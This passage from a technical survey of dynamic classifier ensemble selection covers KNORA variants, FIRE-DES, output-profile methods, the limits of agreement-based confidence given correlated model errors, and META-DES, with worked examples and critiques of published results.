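| Vote of all 100 classifiers | 96.28% |
| Best static group | 96.45% |
| LCA, a posteriori | 97.40% |
| Eliminate, plain or weighted | 97.52% |
| Perfect selector | 99.95% |

Eliminate made a third fewer errors than the vote of the whole pool. Union did better than static selection but worse than LCA. Only OLA and the a priori method did worse than static selection, so on these digits the discouraging result held for two of the four older methods. Those two methods ignore which class the classifier predicts for the query, and Ko suggests that this matters more with ten classes.

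Eliminate's lead over LCA is much less secure. It is about 72 images out of 60,089, and the thesis reports each method's best result over neighbourhood sizes from 1 to 30. A better argument for Eliminate is that its accuracy stayed about level as the neighbourhood grew, probably because it can shrink a neighbourhood that is too large. LCA and the a posteriori method became less accurate. However, both were more accurate than Eliminate when the pool had fewer than 70 classifiers, perhaps because a small pool seldom contains a classifier with a long perfect record.

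Eliminate worked best with a neighbourhood size of 7, at which it selected 76 of the 100 classifiers on average. Most digits are easy, and on those it removes only the doubtful minority of classifiers. Union removed almost none, since nearly every classifier is right on at least one neighbour.

The results were mixed on six datasets with pools of ten classifiers. In one experiment on image segments, Eliminate reached 78.3% accuracy, while the single best classifier reached 84.1%. Ko considered these tests less convincing because the pools and datasets were so small. Even on the digits, selection improved accuracy less than adding training data did. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 150,000 images reached 98.57%.

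### When the neighbourhood shrinks to one class

Suppose that A also errs on the third neighbour. Then no classifier is right on all three nearest neighbours, so Eliminate shrinks the neighbourhood to the nearest two, both with label 1, and selects A and D. But D always answers 1, so being right on two neighbours of class 1 is no evidence that it can recognise a 0. B is right on six of the seven neighbours but gets no vote, because its one error is on the nearest.

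Here A and D agree, so D's vote makes no difference. In a larger pool, classifiers like D can outnumber the ones that distinguish the classes. The risk is greatest in imbalanced data, where one class is much rarer than the other. Many classifiers then give the common label throughout a region, and shrinking can remove the few examples of the rare class that those classifiers get wrong.

Oliveira, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018), in *K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection*, proposed two variants that change only how the neighbourhood shrinks. KNORA-Borderline (KNORA-B) drops the farthest neighbour it can remove while keeping every class in the original neighbourhood represented. If it can't drop any neighbour without losing a class, and no classifier is right on all that remain, it applies ordinary Eliminate to the original neighbourhood.

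In their illustration, the query has five neighbours. After two are removed, the third-nearest is the only one left of its class. KNORA-Eliminate removes it next, then selects a classifier that assigns everything nearby to the other class and so misclassifies the query. KNORA-B removes the second-nearest instead, then selects a classifier that is correct on the two remaining neighbours, one from each class, and on the query.

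The rule does not help in the altered seven-neighbour example. KNORA-B drops the four farthest neighbours and then the second, which leaves the first, with label 1, and the third, with label 0. No classifier is right on both, so KNORA-B reverts to Eliminate, which selects A and D again.

KNORA-Borderline-Imbalanced, or KNORA-BI, protects only the rare class. Working inward from the farthest neighbour, it may drop any example of the common class, but it may drop a rare one only if every class still present keeps at least one example. In the altered example, the answer depends on which class is rare in the data as a whole. If label 1 is rare, KNORA-BI keeps only the first two neighbours, selects A and D, and answers 1. If label 0 is rare, it keeps only the third neighbour, selects B and C, and answers 0. It still lets in classifiers that always predict the rare class.

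This bias can be useful when missing a rare case is the more serious error, but it means that KNORA-BI no longer selects classifiers solely by how likely they are to be right. The bias also suits the metric that Oliveira and colleagues used, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a system separates two classes regardless of how common each is. Perfect separation scores 1, and always giving the same answer scores 0.5.

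They tested 23 methods on 40 small two-class datasets, with a pool of 100 perceptrons and K = 7. KNORA-B and Eliminate had average AUCs of 0.799 and 0.800, a difference that was not statistically significant. KNORA-BI had the highest average, 0.814, and its advantage over Eliminate grew with class imbalance. It was significantly better than 18 of the other 22 methods. The four exceptions included META-DES, which uses a trained model to predict competence and averaged 0.810.

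### FIRE-DES: removing classifiers before the selection

An earlier remedy removes classifiers like C and D before selection begins. The doctoral thesis *FIRE-DES and FIRE-DES++* (Oliveira, 2018) describes it for two classes. If all the query's neighbours have the same label, FIRE-DES keeps the whole pool. If their labels differ, it keeps only the classifiers that correctly label both neighbours in at least one pair from different classes. Oliveira calls such a pair "frienemies", because one shares the query's class and the other does not. If no classifier meets this condition, FIRE-DES keeps the whole pool. Any selection method can then choose from the remaining classifiers.

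The test is meant to keep classifiers whose decision boundary, the line where their answer changes, crosses the region of competence. It is somewhat stricter than that, because a classifier can use both labels within the region and still misclassify every member of one class. For data with more than two classes, *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* describes the aim as removing classifiers that recognise only one class in such a region.

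In the altered example, A and B pass, but C and D do not. Eliminate still shrinks to two neighbours but now selects only A. FIRE-DES therefore handles a case that KNORA-B does not, and Oliveira and colleagues use such cases to explain why adding FIRE-DES improves KNORA-B.

The average AUCs on the 40 datasets were:

| Method | Alone | After FIRE-DES |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of the whole pool | 0.7516 | 0.8058 |
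| Union | 0.7560 | 0.8081 |
| Eliminate | 0.8003 | 0.8055 |
| KNORA-B | 0.7989 | 0.8042 |
| KNORA-BI | 0.8136 | 0.8083 |

Union alone was barely better than a vote of all the classifiers, as expected of a method that excludes so few. After FIRE-DES removed the classifiers that could not distinguish the neighbours' classes, a plain majority vote did as well as Eliminate. On these datasets, then, that removal mattered far more than how the remaining classifiers voted. KNORA-BI got worse with FIRE-DES because it benefits from classifiers that always give the rare label, which FIRE-DES removes.

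These gains are uneven. FIRE-DES changed the pool for only 23% of queries, and it helped most where one class was very rare. It raised Union's AUC from 0.54 to 0.84 on a glass-identification dataset with about 19 common examples for each rare one, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.69 on another glass dataset with a ratio of about two to one.

FIRE-DES also depends on the neighbours' labels being correct. Suppose all seven neighbours truly belong to class 0, but the reference set records one of them as 1. The region then appears to contain both classes, so FIRE-DES discards a classifier that correctly predicts 0 for all seven, and may keep one that wrongly predicts 1 for the mislabelled neighbour. When data are sparse, a query can lie close to a class boundary while all its neighbours come from one side, and FIRE-DES then fails to remove any classifiers.

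*FIRE-DES++* (Cruz, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018) adds a remedy for each problem. Before any query arrives, a filter deletes examples of the common class whose own neighbours mostly have the other label. For each query, the system then takes equal numbers of neighbours from each class, so the region always contains both classes. However, some of these neighbours may be far away. For a query deep inside one class, a classifier's record then depends partly on examples that have little to do with the query, which makes it a poorer estimate of competence there.

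Cruz and colleagues tested every combination of the three steps with eight selection methods on 64 small datasets, most of them imbalanced. The average AUC, in percent, was 80.6 with no extra step, 81.2 with FIRE-DES alone, 82.1 with the filter alone and 83.0 with all three steps, so cleaning the reference data raised it more than removing classifiers did. But when they ranked the eight combinations on each dataset, FIRE-DES alone had the worst average rank, worse than using no extra step. FIRE-DES probably raises AUC a lot on a few very imbalanced datasets, which lifts its average, but often lowers AUC slightly on the others.

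These 2018 comparisons included plain Eliminate and Union among their standard methods but left out the weighted versions. With all three steps added, Eliminate had the best average rank of the eight selection methods and Union came third, with AUCs of 85.2% and 84.2%. This version of Eliminate also beat META-DES, which had an AUC of 82.2%. Random Balance, a method designed for imbalanced data that uses the same group of classifiers for every query, averaged 85.4%, which was not significantly different from Eliminate. For small imbalanced datasets, choosing classifiers for each query therefore had no clear advantage over training a fixed group suited to the imbalance.

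### What the fallback conceals

If every classifier in the pool is wrong on the nearest neighbour, Eliminate cannot select any classifier, however many neighbours it drops. There are at least three rules for this case. Oliveira and colleagues return to the original neighbourhood and use all the classifiers tied for the highest accuracy there. DESlib lets the whole pool vote. brew has an option, labelled as the 2007 version, that starts with two neighbours and adds more until some classifier is right on at least one of them.

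The choice can change the answer. If we remove D from the pool in the original example and A also errs on the nearest neighbour, then A, B and C are all wrong there. The locally best classifier, B, answers 0, and so does the whole pool, by two votes to one. Under the 2007 option, A and B both vote because they are right on the second neighbour, and the result is a tie.

brew's default is meant to follow the first rule, but its published code appears to contain a mistake. It marks each classifier as true or false according to whether it ties for best, and then uses these marks as positions in the list of classifiers. Depending on the version of the underlying software, this either causes an error or hands the vote to the first two classifiers in the pool, whatever their records. A published result for KNORA-E may therefore depend on the software wherever the fallback comes into play.

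All these rules produce an answer even where the evidence is worst. In a two-class task, if every classifier is wrong on the nearest neighbour, they all gave it the same wrong label, so even a perfect selector would have failed on it. If the query closely resembles that neighbour, every classifier may well be wrong on the query too.

In less extreme cases, too, Eliminate's answer doesn't show how well the classifiers did on the neighbours. It returns a label in the same form whether 76 classifiers were right on all seven neighbours or one classifier was right on the nearest and wrong on the next. The number of neighbours left when the neighbourhood stops shrinking would distinguish these cases, and a system could use it to decide when to abstain. FIRE-DES has a similar limitation. For about 2% of the queries in Oliveira's experiments, the neighbours included both classes but no classifier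 was right on two neighbours of different classes. FIRE-DES then kept the whole pool, as it does when all the neighbours belong to the same class.

Even getting every neighbour right is weaker evidence of a classifier's competence when the pool is large. If 100 classifiers guess independently between two labels, the chance that at least one is right on all seven neighbours is 54%, and on the nearest five it is 96%. These figures do not carry over directly to real classifiers, which do better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes. But a search through a hundred classifiers will still sometimes find a perfect record by luck, and Eliminate does not account for how many classifiers it searched.

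## Similar outputs and agreement among classifiers

The methods so far find a query's neighbours by comparing features, so a poor distance measure makes the competence estimate unreliable whatever the selection rule. An alternative is to compare inputs by the labels that the classifiers in the pool give them. Two inputs are similar if each classifier gives them both the same label, even if their features are quite different. Researchers call the space of these outputs the decision space.

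### Output profiles and behaviour-knowledge space

The output profile of an input is the list of answers that all classifiers in the pool give to it. Britto and colleagues give the usual measure of similarity for a pool of M classifiers:

similarity of two inputs = (classifiers that give both inputs the same label) / M

In the seven-neighbour example, the profiles in the order A, B, C, D are:

| | Query | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
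|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 1001 | 1001 | 1101 | 0001 | 1101 | 0001 | 1001 | 1001 |
| Similarity to query | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| True label | unknown | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbours 1, 6 and 7 match the query exactly. On these three, B and C score 2/3, while A and D score 1/3. The ties are unavoidable because classifiers that agree on the query also agree on every exact match. Each score is the share of exact matches whose true label is the classifier's answer to the query.

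Behaviour-knowledge space, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 1995, uses this directly:

1. Make a table with one cell for every possible output profile.
2. Place each reference example in the cell for its profile, and count the true labels in each cell.
3. When a query arrives, find its cell and return the most common label there.
4. Abstain if the cell is empty or the most common label has too small a share.

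If the seven neighbours were the whole reference set, the query's cell would contain one example of class 1 and two of class 0. The method would return class 0 with an estimated competence of 2/3, or abstain if the system required a competence of at least 0.8. Few of the selection methods in the previous sections include an abstention step.

With M classifiers and L classes, there are L^M cells, which quickly becomes too many to fill. Four classifiers and two classes give 16 cells, but a hundred classifiers give more than 10^30. Almost all of those will be empty, and many queries will match no reference example exactly.

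### Multiple classifier behaviour and K-nearest output profiles

Multiple classifier behaviour, or MCB, accepts partial matches. As Britto and colleagues describe it, the procedure is:

1. Find the K reference examples nearest to the query by their features.
2. Keep only those whose profile similarity to the query exceeds a threshold.
3. Compute each classifier's local accuracy on the examples that remain.
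4. If one classifier is clearly better than the rest, return its answer.
5. Otherwise, return the majority answer of the whole pool.

With a threshold of 0.75, only the three exact matches remain in the example. B and C tie for first place, so the method falls back on the vote of the whole pool, which is tied two to two. The fallback discards useful evidence, since the matches favour 0 by two to one. Ties for first place will be common in a large pool when the threshold admits only exact matches, because a classifier can then win alone only if no other classifier gives the same answer.

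With a threshold of 0.7, all seven neighbours remain, and MCB reduces to OLA with a check on the winner's lead. B then leads A by 0.14, which may or may not count as a clear lead. The threshold matters this much partly because C and D each give the same answer on every input, which makes every pair of inputs at least 50% similar without providing information about either input.

In the META-DES paper, Cruz and colleagues instead describe MCB as selecting every classifier whose accuracy on the similar examples exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, B and C would vote and the answer would be 0.

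K-nearest output profiles (KNOP) ignores features and searches the whole reference set for the K examples whose output profiles are most similar to the query's. As Cruz and colleagues describe it, KNOP then works like KNORA-Eliminate, so only classifiers that are right on all K examples vote. If the seven neighbours are again the whole reference set and K is 3, no classifier qualifies. No classifier can ever qualify when the K examples include exact matches with different true labels, because each classifier gives all exact matches the same answer. KNORA-Eliminate would now drop the farthest example, but all three are equally close. Dropping neighbours 7 and 6 leaves A and D to vote, and they answer 1, while dropping neighbour 1 leaves B and C, which answer 0.

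Cruz and colleagues see it as an advantage that these methods don't depend on feature distance, and as a drawback that they ignore each classifier's local expertise. Another drawback is that profiles cannot reveal that an input is novel. An airplane that every cat-and-dog classifier labels a cat has the same profile as an obvious cat, so KNOP would estimate the pool's competence from its excellent record on obvious cats.

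### Agreement without neighbours

Other methods use only how strongly the classifiers agree. The vote margin is the number of votes for the most popular answer minus the number for the runner-up. Ambiguity is the share of classifiers that disagree with the group's answer. With two classes, each can be computed from the other. With more classes, the margin can vary while ambiguity stays the same. For example, if ten classifiers split 6–4, the margin is 2, and if they split 6–1–1–1–1, the margin is 5, but ambiguity is 0.4 in both cases.

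Systems usually use these measures to choose among groups of classifiers. Before any query arrives, a search algorithm assembles many accurate groups from the pool. If all the groups give the query the same answer, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it uses the group with the largest margin or the lowest ambiguity. Cruz and colleagues describe ambiguity as measured on the query, whereas the formula in Britto and colleagues' review averages it over the query's neighbours. Neither version uses the neighbours' true labels.

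In the example, suppose the groups are A with D and B with C. Both have zero ambiguity on the query, but they give opposite answers. Cruz and colleagues note that such ties are common and that systems break them at random. They also report that some overtrained classifiers dominate the outcome without being more accurate.

Choosing the group most in agreement has a more basic problem. A group of five copies of one classifier has zero ambiguity on every input, so it would always rank first. The criterion is sensible only if the groups are already diverse, because agreement is evidence only to the extent that the classifiers could have disagreed.

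### The argument from independence

The usual argument for trusting agreement goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. A majority vote becomes more reliable with more voters if each voter does better than chance and their errors are independent (summarised in Bugaud, 2026, *Hidden Clones*). Unanimity is then very strong evidence that the answer is right. Suppose five classifiers with independent errors are each right 90% of the time on a task with two equally common classes. All five are right on 59% of queries and all five are wrong on 0.001%, so about one unanimous answer in 59,000 is wrong.

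But classifiers in a pool usually learn from the same data. Suppose the training labels mark a certain harmless pattern in mammograms as suspicious, and 5% of queries show this pattern. All five classifiers learn the mistake and get these queries wrong. On the other 95%, they are right 90% of the time and err independently, as before. About 8% of their unanimous answers are then wrong. With twenty such classifiers the figure rises to 30%, because independent errors leave fewer correct answers unanimous, while all twenty still agree on the shared mistake.

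A common way to express the loss is an effective number of voters. If each pair of N classifiers has correlation ρ in whether they are right, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives it as

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred classifiers are equivalent to 3.26 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 3.33. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point using the variance of the share of correct votes. As the pool grows, this variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ, where p is the classifiers' accuracy and ρ is their correlation. For an accuracy of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation stays above 16 percentage points however large the pool is.

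Errors can be correlated across questions even if the models err independently on each one, because some questions are harder than others. *Multi-agent Scaling* considers repeated answers from one language model, whose errors are correlated for this reason. As the number of answers grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Strong agreement then shows that the model consistently gives the same answer, which may be wrong.

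Agreement can still establish correctness if wrong answers are scattered. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of all the wrong ones, then any answer given more than 1/L of the time must be correct. Here L measures how scattered the wrong answers are, not the number of classes. If wrong answers are spread evenly over three alternatives, L is 3 and a share above one third is enough. With two classes there is only one possible wrong answer, so L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees correctness.

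### How often classifiers share errors

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compares the errors of several kinds of classifier trained on the same 2,000 small photographs and tested on 500 others. Random forest and XGBoost, which both combine decision trees, had highly correlated errors, as did two plain neural networks. The errors of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were only weakly correlated with those of the other types. Mixing types of classifier therefore gave some protection against shared errors. Mixing language models fine-tuned on financial news gave less protection, probably because these models all share the same basic architecture.

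Language models that answer multiple-choice questions are classifiers too, and researchers can check whether two of them choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two public leaderboards:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both err | If errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
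| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models. Using models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

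Random choice is a lenient baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models may favour certain positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that allows for such preferences, but it has only 46 science questions to compare, so its evidence of shared errors is suggestive at best. The wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared were also confident, so requiring confidence as well as agreement would not have removed them. Agreement is misleading whether a shared error comes from shared training or from a tempting option, so the distinction hardly matters for estimating competence.

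Some agreement on wrong answers is unavoidable when there are few options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with three wrong options each. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Whenever four or more models chose a wrong option on the same question, at least two must have chosen the same wrong option, even if their errors were independent.

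Bugaud found that seventeen models that answer questions about images, from eight families, were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the best model was right but the majority wrong on 2.5% of questions. Having each family vote internally and then cast a single vote, weighted by the family's accuracy, corrected about a quarter of these errors. But it also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a much larger set of easier questions, because weaker families gained influence despite the weighting. This roughly cancelled the gain. Giving the stronger families even more weight raised overall accuracy by half a percentage point.

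Some shared errors arise because models follow the same convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six of 198 problems on which a panel of four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two were grading mistakes. In one of the other four, every model set up a calculation about an accelerating object the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. No measure of agreement can flag an error like this, because all four models give the same answer.

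The rate of such errors varies widely with the difficulty of the questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers from a medical question-answering system were unanimous on 55% to 59% of the questions in three benchmarks, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a benchmark of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The same unanimous vote can therefore correspond to a competence of 0.87 or 0.21, depending on the questions. To estimate competence, a system has to measure how often unanimous answers are right on labelled examples like the query. Behaviour-knowledge space does this by looking up the cell for a unanimous profile.

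*Unanimously Wrong* also tests whether models change an agreed answer when the system retrieves evidence against it and asks again. They changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Merely instructing a model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers. Testing an answer against new evidence therefore distinguishes right from wrong answers better than collecting more votes does, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change.

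### Confidence compared with a model's usual level

Classifiers differ in how confident they usually are, so the same confidence can be high for one and low for another. In *Ensemble selection based on classifier prediction confidence*, Nguyen, Luong and colleagues (2020) gave each classifier its own confidence threshold and let it vote only when its confidence passed that threshold. They chose the thresholds to minimise the group's errors on the training data. This method needs neither neighbours nor agreement among classifiers.

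Liu and Zhang (2026), in *BPE*, short for Behavioral Profiling Ensemble, replace the threshold with a continuous weight and need no labels to set it. They measure confidence by negative entropy, which is highest when a classifier puts all its probability on one class. Before deployment, they add random noise to the training inputs and record the mean and standard deviation of each classifier's confidence on them. For a query,

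z = (confidence on the query − usual confidence) / standard deviation

weight = exp(λz) / (sum of exp(λz) over all classifiers)

where λ controls how strongly the weights favour high values of z. The answer comes from the weighted average of the classifiers' probabilities.

Suppose one classifier usually gives its answers a probability of about 0.98 but gives this one 0.96, so its z is −1. Another usually gives 0.71 but gives this one 0.86, so its z is 2. With λ = 1, the second classifier gets 95% of the weight although it is less confident. This makes sense if the second classifier is sure only when it has reason to be, but the profile doesn't show whether that is true, because it doesn't record whether the classifier was right. A poor classifier can also be unusually confident. Liu and Zhang found that every method they tested lost accuracy when the pool included obviously unsuitable models,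 and they recommend screening the pool first.

On 42 datasets, BPE was more accurate than established dynamic selection methods, and it stores only two numbers per classifier. But its weights are purely relative, so they are the same whether every classifier is three standard deviations less confident than usual or three standard deviations more confident. A system therefore cannot use the weights to decide when to abstain. The z values might help, but they may be unreliable far from the training data, where the confidence of ReLU networks tends to rise.

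### Agreement among equally accurate models

Training the same type of model several times with different random starting points can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree on individual inputs. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use such models to decide when to defer to a human expert. For two classes, their score is

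consistency = |average probability of class 1 − 0.5| − average change in each model's probability when the input changes slightly

If three models give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first term is 0.3. If small random changes to the input shift these probabilities by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. If they shift them by 0.2, it falls to 0.1. The second term catches inputs on which the models agree but could easily have answered differently. The system defers when the score is below a threshold. (One passage in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the algorithm and the results are consistent with deferring low scores.)

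Banerjee and colleagues tested this on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, using a hundred fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT. About 40% of errors went undetected with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all hundred. Most of the improvement came from the first ten models. The remaining errors are presumably ones that the copies share, which more copies would not expose. Catching errors this way also meant deferring often. The models were wrong on about 17% of test cases, and the rule for setting the threshold allowed the system to defer up to 15 percentage points more than that, or nearly a third of all cases.

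### Agreement without running the whole pool

Methods that use output profiles or votes must run every classifier on every query. The Metacognitive Selective Ensemble of Lee and colleagues avoids this by running all ten models only on the first sensor reading, to choose the three it starts with. It relies on a model's errors tending to persist while the person wearing the sensor continues the same activity.

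Each model has a small companion program, trained on labelled examples, that predicts whether the model's current answer is wrong. The program's inputs include the model's agreement with the other two active models, its own probabilities, how confidently any other active model disagrees, and how often its answer has changed over the last five readings. Training on labels lets the program learn how strongly agreement indicates a correct answer for that model, without assuming that errors are independent.

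When the program rejects a model, the system picks a replacement from a table prepared in advance. For each model and each class it might wrongly predict, the table records how often every other model was right when that error occurred. The system therefore doesn't have to run any candidates to find one likely to correct the error. The replacement starts with the next reading.

Lee and colleagues found this method more accurate than keeping the same three models throughout, in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and model type. It was also more accurate than a vote of all ten models in 11 combinations. On the two datasets they analysed in detail, most of the gain came from readings that five to seven of the ten models classified correctly, where the choice of three matters most. On one of these datasets, it did worse than the fixed three when at most two of the ten were right. Correcting every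 failure to reject a wrong model would have raised accuracy by 2.84 percentage points on average, while correcting every rejection of a right model would have raised it by only 0.10. If the system rejects all three models at once, it still returns an answer by letting them vote, and it keeps them for the next reading.

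## Competence predicted by a statistical or trained model

Local accuracy, the KNORA rules and the vote margin are fixed formulas. Their designers decide in advance how much a near neighbour or a unanimous vote should count, and the labelled examples only supply the values that go into the formula. The companion programs of Lee and colleagues instead learn from the labels how much each should count. Two older methods lead up to this idea. DES-RRC replaces the record of right and wrong answers with a statistical model of the classifier, and META-DES trains a second classifier to predict the first one's errors.

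### A random stand-in for the classifier

OLA counts a correctly classified neighbour the same whether the classifier gave the true label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, although the first is weaker evidence that the classifier is competent on the query. The a priori estimate uses the probability of the true label, but not how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. With three classes, a classifier that gives the true label 0.4 is correct if the other two labels get 0.3 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6.

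DES-RRC takes both points into account. Woloszynski and Kurzynski (2011), in *A probabilistic model of classifier competence for dynamic ensemble selection*, built it around a "randomized reference classifier" (RRC), an imaginary classifier that draws a random score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Soft Confusion Matrix Classifier for Stream Classification* (2021) defines these random scores so that each equals, on average, the real classifier's score for that class. The real classifier's competence at a reference example is then the probability that the true class gets the highest random score.

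Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the true class a score of 0.6. If the random score for that class is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, and the other class gets the remainder, the true class scores higher in 75% of draws. If the random score is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, its average is still 0.6, but the true class scores higher in only 62.5% of draws. The result depends on the spread as well as the average, so someone has to choose the spread.

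Woloszynski and Kurzynski chose beta distributions, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Their code, hosted by MathWorks, uses one curve per class. Trajdos and Kurzynski (2019), in *Randomized Reference Classifier with Gaussian Distribution and Soft Confusion Matrix*, call this choice the method's main disadvantage, because its only justification is geometric (it treats the scores as pieces of a randomly divided line) and has little to do with how the classifier behaves on labelled examples. They use Gaussian distributions, whose spread they can adjust to that behaviour. *Building an Ensemble of Classifiers via Randomized Models of Ensemble Members* (2021) instead retrains the classifier on resampled data to measure how much its scores vary, which takes much more computation.

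The next step carries these probabilities over to the query. With C for the probability at a reference example and d for its distance from the query, *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* gives

competence on the query = sum of C × exp(−d²) over all reference examples

Classifiers that beat random guessing get a vote. As printed, the sum grows with the size of the reference set, so it must be divided by the total weight before it can be compared with 1/L.

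The formula removes the need to choose K, but its weights depend heavily on the unit of distance. With seven examples at distances 1 to 7, the nearest gets 95% of the weight, compared with 39% when the weights are 1 divided by distance. If every distance is ten times smaller, the formula gives the nearest 17%, close to equal weighting.

### META-DES: learning which records to trust

In META-DES, Cruz and colleagues treat "is this classifier right here?" as a second classification problem. The thing to classify is a pair, made up of one base classifier and one input, and the two classes are "competent" and "incompetent". The method works as follows:

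1. Train the pool on one part of the training data.
2. Run the pool on another part, and keep only the examples on which agreement among the classifiers is below 70%.
3. For each of these examples and each classifier, compute 21 numbers about the classifier, and note whether it labels the example correctly.
4. Train a small neural network to predict, from the 21 numbers, whether the classifier is right.
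5. When a query arrives, compute the same numbers for every classifier, using the reference set. The classifiers that the network labels competent vote on the answer.

The 21 numbers, called meta-features, come in five groups:

| Group | What it records | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, right or wrong | Whether the classifier labels each of the 7 nearest neighbours correctly | 7 |
| Neighbours, probability | The probability the classifier reports on each of those neighbours | 7 |
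| Local accuracy | The share of the 7 neighbours it labels correctly | 1 |
| Output profiles | Whether it is right on each of the 5 examples with the most similar output profiles | 5 |
| Confidence | How far the input lies from the classifier's decision boundary, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 |

In the seven-neighbour example, where OLA prefers classifier B and classifier rank prefers A, the first group is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 for A and 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 for B. Labelled training examples can help in choosing between such records. If the list always runs from nearest to farthest, the network can learn how much more an error on the nearest neighbour matters than an error on the seventh.

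The meta-features don't identify the classifier, so the network learns a single rule for the whole pool. They also don't include the classifier's answer on the query, so in a two-class task the network can label two classifiers competent when they give opposite answers and only one can be right.

Cruz and colleagues train on low-agreement examples because selection matters most when the pool is divided. With two classes and agreement below 70%, between 30% and 70% of the classifiers are right on every training example, so the training set contains no inputs that nearly all the classifiers get right. This may not hurt selection, since a vote on those inputs will usually be right anyway, but it makes the network's output a doubtful estimate of absolute competence on an easy query.

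### Why 20,000 rows are not 20,000 pieces of evidence

Each pair of an example and a classifier gives one row of training data, so 200 examples and 100 classifiers give 20,000 rows if every example passes the agreement filter. Cruz and colleagues present this as a way around a shortage of labelled data, because adding classifiers to the pool enlarges the network's training set.

However, the 200 examples still have only 200 labels. Suppose 60 of the 100 classifiers answer 0 on an example and 40 answer 1. The example's label determines which group is marked "competent" and which "incompetent", so a wrong label makes all 100 rows wrong. The 100 rows also describe each classifier's record on the same seven neighbours, and the classifiers resemble one another because they learned from overlapping samples of the same data.

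The extra rows give the network a wider variety of records, which helps it learn what distinguishes the 60 from the 40. But they can't show whether that distinction holds in parts of the input space that the 200 examples don't cover.

The dependence can also make the network look better during training than it is. Cruz and colleagues set aside 25% of the data to decide when to stop training. If they split the data by row, most examples would have had rows in both parts, so the check would partly have tested the network on examples it had already learned from.

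### The results on 30 datasets

Cruz and colleagues compared META-DES with eight other dynamic methods, including OLA, LCA, both KNORA methods and KNOP. They used 30 datasets and pools of 100 perceptrons, and repeated each experiment with 20 random splits. By their count, META-DES had the highest accuracy on 18 datasets. It did worse on others, including two artificial datasets with only two features. On one of these, OLA reached 98.7% and META-DES 93.2%. With so few features, neighbours are probably a good guide, so a trained predictor has less to add.

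META-DES came first on 18 of the 30 datasets, but Cruz and colleagues had tuned the agreement threshold and the number of output profiles on 11 of them. They used the reference sets for this, not the test sets. The tuning doesn't seem to explain much of the result, since META-DES came first on 7 of those 11 datasets and on 11 of the other 19.

The second qualification is an apparent copying error. The paper reports META-DES's accuracy in two tables, one for the comparison with dynamic methods and one for the comparison with static ones, and they disagree about two medical datasets:

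| Dataset | Table of dynamic methods | Table of static methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weaning | 87.15% | 79.67% |
| Laryngeal1 | 79.67% | 83.43% |

The first table has the same figure for Weaning as for the dataset just above it, and its Laryngeal1 figure is the one the second table gives for Weaning, so the second table is more likely to be right. Using the second table's figures, META-DES still ranks first on Laryngeal1 but falls behind five other methods on Weaning, which reduces the count to 17.

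META-DES also beat the single-criterion methods on several of the smallest datasets, where labelled examples are hardest to spare.

### META-DES.Oracle

*META-DES.Oracle* (Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, 2018) expanded the 21 meta-features to 67, in 15 groups. The additions include classifier rank, a version of local class accuracy and the RRC probabilities. Some of the features may be useless or misleading for a given dataset, so the method uses particle swarm optimisation to search through subsets of them. It looks for the subset that brings the network's estimates closest to those of the perfect selector, which assigns 1 to every classifier that is right and 0 to every one that is wrong. The selected classifiers then vote with weights equal to their estimated competence.

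An artificial problem shows how well this approach can work. Each of two classes occupies several separate regions of a plane, with curved edges, and the pool contains five linear classifiers. The best of them is right 53.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while a perfect selector would reach 99.5%. META-DES reached 94.5% and META-DES.Oracle 97%, so a pool of very poor classifiers can be useful if they are right in different places and a selector can predict where. The conditions were favourable, with 500 reference examples in only two dimensions.

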